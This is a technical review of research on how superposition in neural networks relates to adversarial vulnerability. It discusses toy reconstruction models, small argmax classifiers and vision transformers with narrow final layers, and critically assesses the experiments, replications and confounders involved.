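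Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, looked for the same incentive in SAEs trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They define the effective interference between two features as

overlap × frequency of co-activation × average product of their strengths when both are active

Effective interference is zero for features that never occur together, however much they overlap. In a simple SAE, a small training step on an input where only two features are active provably reduces their overlap or, to first order, leaves it unchanged. Pairs that rarely occur together rarely get this correction. During training, total squared overlap rose while squared effective interference fell from its peak, so the overlap had shifted to pairs that rarely occur together.

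That held for SAEs with tightly constrained weights. When Costa and Tolooshams loosened the constraints, some pairs of features that were often active together moved towards positive overlap, as in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. Costa and Tolooshams measured directions in the SAEs, so their results show what training does with realistic activations but not how features are arranged in Pythia.

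*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) also reports positive overlap, among features learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Attributes that often occur together, such as "shiny" and "metal", overlapped by about 0.15, well above the level for random directions. Training therefore doesn't always produce local almost-orthogonal bases. It is safer to conclude that training fits the overlaps to the combinations in the data, sometimes by removing overlap and sometimes by using it.

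### Dense, unequal and hierarchical features

The argument requires features to be sparse enough that sharing a dimension can lower the loss. Shi and colleagues review a variant of the toy model, by Scherlis and colleagues, in which this is possible only if E[f⁴]/E[f²]² is above 3, where f is the feature's value. If a feature is present with probability p, and is +1 or −1 with equal chance when present and 0 otherwise, this ratio is 1/p, so the feature must be present on fewer than a third of inputs. Denser features in that model either get their own dimension or are dropped. Dropped features also cause errors, but not through interference.

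Training penalizes false readings of minor features only lightly, because the interference sum in L_1 weights each error by the importance of the feature that receives it. In the variant reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the most important features get their own dimensions and only a middle group shares dimensions. An unusual combination would then mostly corrupt features with little influence on the answer. This protection weakens as sparsity increases. In Elhage and colleagues' models, superposition began with the least important features and eventually included all of them.

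Differences in frequency can change the geometry abruptly. Elhage and colleagues started with the pentagon, with each feature active on 5 per cent of inputs, and made one feature rarer. Its neighbours moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposed pairs. In the pentagon, certain pairs produce a false reading of a third feature, while in the new arrangement opposed features only cancel each other. A modest change in the data can therefore change which combinations fail and how.

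Hierarchies are a harder test, because a dog is always a mammal but dogs and cats are alternatives. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between the directions for a specific concept and its parent category, even though the two constantly occur together. Subtracting the parent's direction leaves a remainder that is almost perpendicular to the parent. The remainders of two siblings, such as dog and cat, have a similarity of about −0.30. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) calls this pattern of right angles between levels and overlap within a level "conditional orthogonality".

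This fits the argument, since a specific concept doesn't disturb its parent's readout, while alternatives interfere with each other. But if a parent's direction is close to the average of its children's, subtracting it from each child's direction gives similar numbers whatever the network has learned. If four children leave remainders of equal length that sum to zero, the average similarity between those remainders is −0.33. Dogs and cats also often appear together, so rarity doesn't obviously explain their negative overlap.

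### More data and more combinations

Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the incentive. Elhage and colleagues point out that a toy model fitted to unlimited sparse data still does best by using superposition, so the vulnerability may remain. Training against worst-case inputs could help, since it changes the objective. Changing how often combinations appear could also help, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) extracted 21,718 concepts from the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. These concepts form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion sets of three.

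Qu and Xie tested how such gaps affect CLIP, a network that matches images to text. They generated 200,000 images, each showing a familiar object with a second concept, and measured how often the two occurred together in its training captions compared with chance. This measure had a correlation of 0.97 with CLIP's accuracy, which was 14 percentage points lower for the rarest 5 per cent of pairings than for the most common 5 per cent. A much larger model reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Training on photographs with unusual objects pasted into them nearly closed the gap on new photographs of that type, but made little difference on the generated images.

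Rare pairings of familiar things therefore cause errors in a widely used network. Qu and Xie did not measure overlaps between features, so the errors could come from interference, from missing support from the context as with "Christmas", or from something unrelated to superposition.

However, a network may not need to see every combination. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise two properties, such as colour and shape, but withheld some pairings. Accuracy on the withheld pairings improved with a greater variety of values and pairings in training, but not with more images of the same pairings. With enough variety, the networks represented an image roughly as the sum of one vector per property. Uselis and colleagues prove that if this structure is exact, two pairings per value are enough to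 generalise to all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The large pretrained networks they tested, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen pairings but were far from perfect.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on objects that never appeared together in its training data and predicts its performance from how often each object appeared separately. More data about individual objects can therefore help with combinations missing from the training data.

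Features interfere only where they share a subspace, according to *Spectral Superposition* (2026). Adding vectors does not prevent interference by itself, since the pentagon's features also add up and still interfere. In Huang and Hahn's toy model, two perpendicular subspaces protect all 400 pairs that take one feature from each group, including any that were missing from training. Two features from the same group are not protected, and more natural data would not help, because it never contains those features together.

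## Attacks on toy reconstruction models

The toy reconstruction model is the easiest setting in which to test whether an attacker can exploit overlaps between features, because W^T W gives every overlap directly. Two studies have trained such networks with different amounts of superposition and measured how much a small change to the input worsens the reconstruction.

### The original attack

Elhage and colleagues traced the weakness to the off-diagonal entries of W^T W. Each non-zero off-diagonal entry in a feature's row links that feature's readout to another input, and an attacker can use all of these links at once. They limited the L2 norm of each attack to a tenth of the average L2 norm of the inputs.

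The most effective change is parallel to the feature's row, and it moves the readout by the size of the change times the length of the row. In the pentagon, the row for feature 1 is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), which has a length of 1.58, so the attacker can move the readout 1.58 times as far as in a network that gives feature 1 its own dimension. The square of this length, 2.5, equals the pentagon's number of features per dimension. The two are equal whenever the features have length one and fill the available dimensions evenly, so vulnerability should rise with features per dimension, as long as the ReLU lets the change through.

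Elhage and colleagues first searched for attacks by following the gradient, but this worked badly on very sparse inputs. If the input to a ReLU is well below zero, a tiny change leaves its output at zero. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction to follow, even if a larger change would switch the ReLU on. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a network look more robust than it is. In the pentagon with a bias of −0.31, for example, an input with no active features gives a zero gradient for every output. Yet a change of size 0.25 along the row for feature 1 raises that feature's readout to 0.40, so its output is 0.09 after adding the bias.

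In the sparsest cases the ReLUs were off 99 per cent of the time. Since superposition increases with sparsity, gradient masking could have made the networks with the most superposition look the safest. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the attacks analytically rather than using gradients. They scaled each feature's row of W^T W to the permitted size to get one candidate attack per feature, then used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension as sparsity changed.

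They pointed out that someone with a "superposition maximalist stance" could use the same mechanism to predict other known facts about adversarial examples, such as their transfer between networks and the lower accuracy of networks trained to resist them. But they did not adopt that stance, and considered it very unclear which toy results carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed the later evidence in 2026, still regard the mechanism's importance in deep networks as unresolved.

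### Thirty networks of different sparsity

An attack calculated from the overlaps can show that they are exploitable, but not that an attacker who knows nothing about them would find the weakness. Gorton and Lewis therefore repeated the experiment with a more ordinary attack. They trained 30 networks, each compressing 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units, with feature densities (1 − S, the probability that a feature is active) spaced in equal ratios from 1.0 to 0.1. An average input has 100 active features at density 1.0 and ten at density 0.1. They expressed each network's vulnerability as a multiple of that of the network trained at density 1.0, which has no superposition.

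Their attack adds a little noise to the input to reduce gradient masking, then takes a single step along the gradient of the reconstruction error. The budget is again 10 per cent of the average input norm. Gorton and Lewis also preferred this attack because the calculated attack maximizes the change in one output, whereas the reconstruction error sums the squared errors of all outputs. A different change may therefore do more harm overall.

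They also ran the original attack on their own networks and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. Superposition began at a density of about 0.6, and at about 0.25 the networks began to pack features more tightly than in opposed pairs. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, except for one pronounced dip.

The correlation of 0.99 is not surprising, because the networks differ only in sparsity, and any two quantities that rise steadily with sparsity will be strongly correlated across them. The length of the rows in W^T W also suggests a close relation. That calculation doesn't determine whether the ReLU and the biases, which remove much of the interference on ordinary inputs, would also stop the attacks, but in these networks they did not.

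Features per dimension is a reasonable measure in this model, but it does not transfer easily to others. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, object that it requires known features and that rescaling the weights changes it arbitrarily, so that doubling every weight would quadruple it. The second objection does not apply to the toy reconstruction model, because the model uses the same matrix to compress and rebuild the input, and doubling the weights would ruin the reconstruction. (Gorton and Lewis's printed formula for the measure divides by the number of features instead of the number of hidden units. This must be a slip, since 100 features of length one would then give a value of only 1.)

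Gorton and Lewis drew each network as a graph to see how the gradient attack worked. Each point is a feature, and the thickness of the line between two features represents the square of their overlap. A clean input activated relatively few features, with little interference among them. The attacked input activated many interfering features at once. In a network they trained on attacked inputs, both kinds of input activated only a few features.

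These graphs fit the small-nudge form, and the contrast between the two networks suggests that the pattern depends on feature geometry as well as the size of the change. However, the graphs are only illustrations. Squaring the overlaps also removes their signs, so a graph looks the same whether the contributions add up or cancel. A comparison with random noise of equal size would have strengthened the evidence.

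### The dip at opposed pairs

The dip occurs when the networks arrange their features in opposed pairs, which Gorton and Lewis call antipodal superposition. This arrangement is unusually stable. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features per dimension stayed close to 2 over a wide range of sparsity because the features stayed in opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis saw a similar plateau, but vulnerability fell there, so it does not depend on features per dimension alone.

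Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they conjecture that some patterns of interference are easier to attack than others, even when total superposition is the same. Two properties of opposed pairs could protect them. With a bias of zero, an attack moves the two readouts in a pair by the same amount in opposite directions, and the ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero, which removes much of the damage. Each feature also overlaps with only one other, so the attacker cannot combine small contributions from many features.

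The dip could also come partly from the attack. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it vanishes where the reconstruction is perfect. Opposed pairs reconstruct an input perfectly when only one feature of each pair is active, so the added noise determines the direction of the single gradient step. The pentagon needs a negative bias, which causes small errors even on such inputs, so the gradient is not zero. A large dip is unlikely under the calculated attack, which does not use gradients, because the correlation there is 0.99. A stronger attack on the same networks, with many steps and random starting points, would help separate the two explanations.

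### What else changes with sparsity

Gorton and Lewis call sparsity their instrumental variable. An instrumental variable influences the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Sparsity does not meet the second condition, because changing it changes the test inputs as well as the training data. As density falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the average norm of an input falls from about 5.8 to 1.8, so the attacker's budget shrinks from 0.58 to 0.18.

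Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the inputs change, but argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are on and less of an attack can get through. The smaller budget also biases the test against their result if harm is measured as the absolute increase in error. But if harm is measured relative to the error on clean inputs, the bias could go the other way, because sparse inputs are easier to reconstruct and a small clean error makes any increase look large.

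As a cross-check, Gorton and Lewis point to their adversarially trained networks, where superposition changed although the data did not, and vulnerability followed the same trend. This evidence is weaker than it seems because adversarial training targets robustness directly and may also achieve it by means other than changing superposition. They found that these networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

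A cleaner test would use the same inputs and budget for all 30 networks. Changing the number of hidden units instead of the sparsity would not help much. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling a network's dimensions doubles the number of features it stores, so the number of features per dimension hardly changes as long as features far outnumber dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues avoid this problem in a small classifier by varying the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed.

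Another possible confounder is that a network with more superposition represents more features, so an attacker can change its output through more input directions. The network trained at density 1.0 can pass on only 20 of the 100 dimensions in which its inputs vary, and changes in the other 80 have no effect on its output. But representing more features does not by itself amplify an attack. In a network with 100 dimensions, one for each feature, an input change of size 0.18 would change the output by at most 0.18. Overlaps between features allow the output to change by more than the input did, so the amplification in this model comes from interference.

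### Reconstruction error and wrong answers

Both studies measure harm by reconstruction error, which can rise without causing an error in any later layer. Suppose all 100 features have length one and fill the 20 dimensions evenly, which is the most superposition Gorton and Lewis's networks could have. With five features per dimension, each row of W^T W has length 2.24, so the budget of 0.18 can move one readout by 0.40. If a later layer counts a feature as present only when its readout exceeds 0.5, this shift would not make an absent feature count as present unless other interference added to it, but with a threshold below 0.40 the shift alone would be enough.

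Part of the shift may also be a correct response, because the best attack on a readout changes the target feature itself as well as the features that overlap with it. In the pentagon, 40 per cent of the shift comes from the change to the target, which a perfect network would also reproduce. This part counts as error if the experimenter compares the output with the original input, but not if the comparison is with the altered input. Gorton and Lewis do not specify in their definition which input they used. Interference increases the error in both comparisons, but the error would be a different multiple of the baseline in each. In a classifier, the experimenter can recompute the correct class after the attack and count only the cases where it has not changed, as Stevinson and colleagues do.

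### Small changes, including impossible ones

Both attacks limit only the size of the change, so a feature's value can fall below zero, which never happens in the training data. This makes a large difference when the attacker wants an absent feature to read as present. In the pentagon, most of the overlap with feature 1 is negative, so raising its readout efficiently means lowering features 3 and 4. If those features are absent, their values have to become negative. The table gives the largest change in the readout of feature 1 for an attack of size 1, ignoring the bias and the ReLU. Smaller attacks have proportionally smaller effects.

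| Attack on feature 1 | Change in its readout |
|---|---|
| Raise it, when it has its own dimension | 1.00 |
| Raise it in the pentagon, with negative values allowed | 1.58 |
| Raise it in the pentagon, with the other features absent and no negative values | 1.09 |
| Lower it in the pentagon, when it alone is active and no negative values are allowed | 1.52 |

If every feature must stay at zero or above, superposition barely helps an attacker create a false reading of feature 1 in an otherwise empty input. The attacker can still easily hide feature 1 when it is present by slightly activating features 3 and 4, which oppose it. Some of the measured vulnerability may therefore come from impossible feature values rather than unusual combinations of possible ones. Neither study separates these two causes, though limiting the permitted values would.

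The budget is also too small for attacks that switch on whole features. At a density of 0.1, switching on one absent feature at full strength takes a change of size 1, more than five times the budget, and switching on three takes 1.73, nearly ten times the budget. The experiments therefore directly support the small-nudge form, by showing that many slight changes can add up to a larger error than the network makes on ordinary inputs. They are relevant to the whole-feature form only because both forms depend on the same overlaps. The clean inputs come from each network's training distribution, and the attacks are too small to turn them into rare combinations of fully active features.

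## Attacks on synthetic and image classifiers

Attacking a classifier can show whether interference changes answers as well as readouts, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Stevinson and colleagues built a small classifier for which they could recalculate the correct answer after any attack. They then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

### A task with a recalculable answer

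The small classifier has to find which of several quantities is largest, a task known as argmax. Its input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class. The numbers in each block sum to the evidence for that class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. As in the toy reconstruction model, most of the numbers in any input are zero.

The network consists of two matrices:

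h = W_e x, z = W_d h

The encoder W_e compresses the input x into m dimensions, and the decoder W_d turns the result into k scores. The network predicts the class with the highest score. It has no ReLU, so nothing in it removes small interference.

Row c of the decoder is the class vector w_c, and the score of class c is the readout w_c · h. In the trained networks, the encoder columns for one block all pointed roughly along that class's vector, so the features are the k amounts of evidence, each with its own direction. These directions can all be perpendicular, and the scores can match the evidence exactly, only when m is at least k.

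An attack on this network succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class. If the attacker shifts so much evidence from one class to another that the correct class also changes, the attempt does not count.

### The most effective change

Suppose the network correctly answers j and the attacker wants it to answer t. The attacker must raise the margin z_t − z_j above zero. This margin equals (w_t − w_j) · h, and a change δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so the margin changes by

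g · δ, where g = W_e^T (w_t − w_j)

For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best change of size ε is therefore ε g/||g||, and it moves the margin by ε||g||.

The attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its encoder column and w_t − w_j. If the class vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this overlap is zero for every number outside the blocks of j and t. The attacker can then only reduce the evidence for j and increase the evidence for t, which also brings the input closer to having t as its correct class. In superposition, changing numbers in other blocks also shifts the margin, without changing the evidence for j or t.

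A network with six classes and two dimensions illustrates the difference. Suppose each block has one number and the class vectors, A to F, point to the corners of a regular hexagon. The evidence is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and zero for the rest. Neighbouring vectors overlap by 0.5, so the scores are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The best attack from A to B changes the inputs in these proportions:

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F |
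|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The largest changes are to C and F, which are neither the original class nor the target. A change of total size 0.058 makes the scores of A and B equal, and a slightly larger change makes the network answer B. The evidence is then about 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, so the correct answer is still A. If absent classes cannot have negative evidence, the attack still works but needs a size of 0.076. In a network with six dimensions and perpendicular class vectors, B overtakes A only after a change of size 0.141. By then B also has more evidence, so B is the correct answer.

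The hexagon, like the pentagon, can fail without an attacker. If the evidence is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for C, the scores are 0.35 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.20 for C. The network therefore outputs B, for which there is no evidence. However, Stevinson and colleagues' attacks test only the small-perturbation form of the claim.

### Why alignment is weak evidence

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the change that the formula gives. They ran PGD to increase the error, without setting a target class, and kept the successful attacks. For each one, they used the formula to calculate the best change towards the class that the network had wrongly chosen, and compared it with PGD's change by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92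 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

In 2026, a separate group, Second Look Research, repeated the study and published its retrained image models as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. In the argmax task, it obtained a similarity of 1.00 in all three networks. The group attributes the difference from the original result to letting PGD continue to the best change it could find, whereas the original attack stopped as soon as the answer changed.

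The derivation never uses superposition and holds for any pair of matrices, whether or not the class vectors overlap. These figures are therefore weaker evidence for the role of superposition than they seem. In a linear network, g is the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows gradients, so an attack aimed at one class should match the formula almost automatically. Small deviations arise when PGD has no set target, because the gradient of the error then points towards a mixture of the wrong classes.

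The replicators' own control confirms this. They attacked every ordered pair of classes and found similarities above 0.96 for both successful and failed attacks. The similarities were just as high when the network had room for perpendicular class vectors, even though most attacks then failed.

The replicators also tested random changes, whose similarity to the best attack averaged about zero. When they kept only the random changes that fooled the network, the average rose to 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three networks. With only two dimensions, therefore, even randomly chosen changes align considerably with the best attack if they succeed. PGD's alignment is higher still, so the formula describes its attacks correctly, but it would do so equally well for a network without superposition.

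In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to all the others, then attacked pairs of the remaining classes. The attacks left the inputs of the perpendicular class unchanged, as the formula requires, because that class has no overlap with w_t − w_j. This test is similarly limited, since it shows where an attacker uses the permitted change but not that the perpendicular class is safe. If the correct answer is the perpendicular class, an attacker can still raise a rival's score by adding evidence for other classes that overlap with the rival.

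### Success rates as the classes become more crowded

Success rates are better evidence because the formula does not guarantee them. In a 2025 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues tried 1,000 attacks at each of several sizes on networks with as many dimensions as classes, and none succeeded. In such a network, a change to the input that changes the answer also changes which class is correct.

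The replicators measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly under attack, as the number of classes per dimension increased. The table lists their results in per cent, alongside those reported in the 2026 paper and those they got by running that paper's published code.

| Networks | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
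|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, m = 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Published code, m = 2 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 34.3 | 11.4 |
| Replication, m = 2 | 100 | 79.5 | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| Paper, m = 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |
| Published code, m = 5 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 |
| Replication, m = 5 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 50.6 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls as the number of classes per dimension rises, in both the paper and the replication and at both widths, except that the published code gives a small rise at m = 5 between one and two classes per dimension. The accuracy levels are less certain than the trend. At m = 2 the replicators' networks were more robust than the originals, which the replicators attribute to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. At m = 5 most of their networks were less robust. With two classes per dimension, robust accuracy was 70.5 per cent instead of 97.0, enough to make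 an apparently safe network clearly vulnerable. The replicators attribute the lower robustness to a stronger attack, which used larger steps and five random starting points. The paper describes these random starts, but the published code omits them.

Networks with one class per dimension were nearly, but not completely, immune to attack. Training may not make the class vectors exactly perpendicular and equally long, and any deviation is enough to cause an error when the evidence for two classes is almost equal.

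Reduced capacity cannot easily explain the trend, because networks that failed under attack still classified unaltered inputs almost perfectly. In the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions at two and increased the number of classes from two to eight. With uncorrelated classes and an attack of size 0.1, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) fell only from 100 to 99.6 per cent, while robust accuracy fell from 100 to 56.3 per cent.

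Adding classes also changes the task, since more classes mean more possible wrong answers. The replication's figures allow a rough check on this. A network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 70.5 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for six classes in two dimensions. With five classes in five dimensions, robust accuracy was 97.3 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for four classes in two dimensions. In both comparisons, the network with more classes but fewer per dimension was more robust, so the number of possible wrong answers cannot fully explain the differences in robustness.

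The attack success rates probably understate the vulnerability in some cases. With four uncorrelated classes in two dimensions, the reported robust accuracy was 94.9 per cent for attacks of size 0.05, 88.1 per cent for size 0.1 and 99.4 per cent for size 0.5. An attacker allowed a larger change can always make a smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with attack size. At the largest size, PGD probably often changed the input enough to change its correct class as well, and such attempts do not count as successes. An attack designed to keep the correct class unchanged would give a better estimate.

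The replicators also compared pairs of classes within a network and found that attacks succeeded more often between pairs with stronger interference in the decoder. This is better evidence for the mechanism than an average over whole networks, because every pair shares the same training data and number of dimensions. This result and the near-immunity to attack of networks with one class per dimension support Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that, in this setting, "superposition suffices to create adversarial vulnerability".

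### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack made for one network often works on another that its maker has never examined. Earlier explanations of this transfer look to patterns in the data or the shape of decision boundaries. Stevinson and colleagues add an explanation based on feature geometry, which begins with a property of the formula. If a second network's encoder and class vectors are those of the first after a rotation Q of the whole activation space, its best attack is

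(Q W_e)^T Q (w_t − w_j) = W_e^T (w_t − w_j)

because Q^T Q is the identity matrix. Their activations may look entirely different, but the two networks have the same overlaps and are therefore vulnerable to the same changes in the input.

Networks with different overlaps need different attacks. There are 60 ways to arrange six classes around a hexagon, not counting rotations and reflections. In one network the neighbours of class A may be B and F, while in another they may be C and D. An attack that raises C because C overlaps with the target in the first network may lower the target's score in the second.

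The training data can fix the order. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on data with three patterns of correlation. In the uncorrelated data, each class was active independently of the others. In the paired data, classes tended to appear in fixed pairs. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a circle, and nearby classes were often active together.

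| Data | Similarity of geometry, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 30 classes in 10 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

The replicators found the same order, although their figures for the paired and global data differed because they had to choose some settings themselves. Attacks therefore transfer better between networks with more similar geometries, and the derivation gives a reason to expect this. But the comparison changes the data along with the geometry. In the 2025 version, eight globally correlated classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 34.8 per cent at an attack size of 0.1, compared with 56.3 per cent for uncorrelated classes. Correlated data thus also made the networks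 easier to attack, which could raise transfer by itself. Comparing pairs of networks trained on the same data that happened to develop different geometries would remove this problem.

A further difficulty is that two networks with the same W_e^T W_d^T compute exactly the same scores. Networks that share a geometry up to rotation therefore compute the same function, so they have the same weaknesses with or without superposition. The specific contribution of superposition is that some classes have to overlap when dimensions are scarce, and correlations in the data can make the same classes overlap in both networks.

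### Classes that merge

The replicators found in the paired data that classes that occur together do not always become perpendicular. They varied the probability that one member of a pair was active when the other was, using networks of several widths. In wide networks, the two class vectors stayed nearly perpendicular or moved apart. In the narrowest networks, they moved together as the probability rose, until the pairs occupied roughly three directions. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of merging in their reconstruction models when they had too few dimensions.

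If merging gives two classes the same class vector, their scores are always equal and cannot be used to determine which has more evidence. This matters most when both classes are active, which is common in the paired data. A network with too few dimensions can therefore lose accuracy on common combinations too. Whether superposition causes errors mainly on rare combinations depends on how many dimensions are available as well as on what occurs together in the data.

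### Image classifiers with a narrow final layer

In a real image classifier, nobody has a list of the features or a formula for the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues therefore controlled only the last step, replacing the final layer of standard image networks with the same two matrices as in the argmax task. The encoder compresses the network's output into m dimensions, and the decoder turns these into a score for each class. They trained the whole network at once, from five random starting points for each width.

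Most of the tests used vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into small patches and process them together. Others used ResNet-50, which applies small filters across the image, and MLP-Mixer, which alternately combines information across patches and within them, to check whether the results depend on the type of network. The images came from four collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs from ten and a hundred classes, respectively.

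The test compares two profiles of each successful attack. The latent profile uses only the class vectors. For each class c, it gives w_c · (w_t − w_j), the change in that class's score if the activations move straight from the original class j towards the target t. The input-space profile describes how the change to the pixels relates to each class. Stevinson and colleagues exclude the original and target classes from the comparison, since any successful attack must affect them. A high correlation between the profiles means the attack affects the other classes in the pattern expected from interference in the final layer.

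The table gives the average correlation for each type of network. The average for the ViTs is for attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2/255 of its full range.

| Dimensions per class (m/k) | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
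| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls in every column as the final layer widens. For ViTs, it falls from 0.89 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100. Class vectors can be more crowded on CIFAR-10 even when the ratio of dimensions to classes is the same. At a ratio of 0.2, ten classes share 2 dimensions, whereas a hundred classes share 20, where directions can be much closer to perpendicular. In the ResNets, the average overlap between class vectors at this ratio was 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. The correlation also fell less under larger attacks. With a limit of 8/255, it fell from 0.78 to 0.30 in the CIFAR-10 ViTs.

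Some of this fall would occur regardless of what made the networks vulnerable. Ten vectors spread as evenly as possible in ten dimensions all overlap by the same amount, −0.11, and the measured overlaps averaged 0.12 in size. If every overlap is equal, w_c · (w_t − w_j) is zero for every class except the original and the target. The latent profile is then flat, so the input-space profile has almost no pattern to correlate with. The attack may work just as well, but the final layer's weights can no longer be used to predict anything about the other classes.

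The number of dimensions may also affect the correlation directly. A successful attack has to move the activations at least partly towards the target, and with fewer dimensions, such a move is closer to the direct route on average. A random direction that leads at least slightly towards the target has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the direct route in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. The correlation falls more steeply than this in the CIFAR-10 ViTs, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the fall. Comparing the attacks with random changes that also fool the network, as the replicators did in the argmax task, would show how much of the correlation remains after allowing for this effect.

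### Superposition or lost capacity

A narrow final layer can make class vectors overlap, but it may also discard information that the network needs to classify ordinary images. Stevinson and colleagues tested this alternative by comparing attacks with common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, in ViTs trained on CIFAR-10. Their attacks were again limited to 2/255.

| Dimensions per class (m/k) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
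|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack stays low at every network width. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a general loss of capacity would have lowered both, so the vulnerability must come from something more specific, such as the geometry.

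The same figures weaken the claim that superposition in the final layer makes these networks vulnerable. Widening that layer from two to ten dimensions greatly reduces the overlap between class vectors, but raises accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack falls from about 20 to 15 per cent. In the argmax task, the corresponding change made the network almost immune. Most of the vulnerability in the ViTs must have another source. That source could be superposition in the earlier layers, which the experiment does not change, or something unrelated to superposition. The attack may also be so strong that it hides a difference between the widths, and smaller attacks would help to test this.

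The 2025 version used a different design and found a clearer effect. Stevinson and colleagues trained an ordinary ViT on CIFAR-10, then froze it and trained only the narrow final layer. They divided robust accuracy by clean accuracy to allow for differences between networks. With an attack limit of 0.01, this ratio rose from 61.7 per cent at two dimensions to 69.6 at three, 77.0 at five and 81.8 at ten. When they gave the attacked images to the original ViT, its scores changed in a similar way, but the changes did not lead to wrong answers without the extra compression.

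This comes closer to a causal test because the images and the earlier layers are the same and only the final layer differs. But compression also reduced clean accuracy from 81 to 54 per cent. Even the images that a compressed network classifies correctly may lie closer to a boundary with another class, so that a smaller change would cause an error. Dividing by clean accuracy does not correct for this. The experiment shows that a narrow final layer can make a given change more harmful, but not whether the harm comes from overlapping class vectors or from lost information.

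The ResNet results separate the two explanations better, at least for the profiles. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.5 per cent with two dimensions and 97.2 per cent with ten, and on CIFAR-100 it was about 83 per cent at every width. The correlation between the profiles still fell by more than half on both datasets as the layers widened. A loss of accuracy therefore cannot explain why attacks follow the geometry more closely in narrow layers. The profiles describe the form of successful attacks but do not measure how often attacks succeed.

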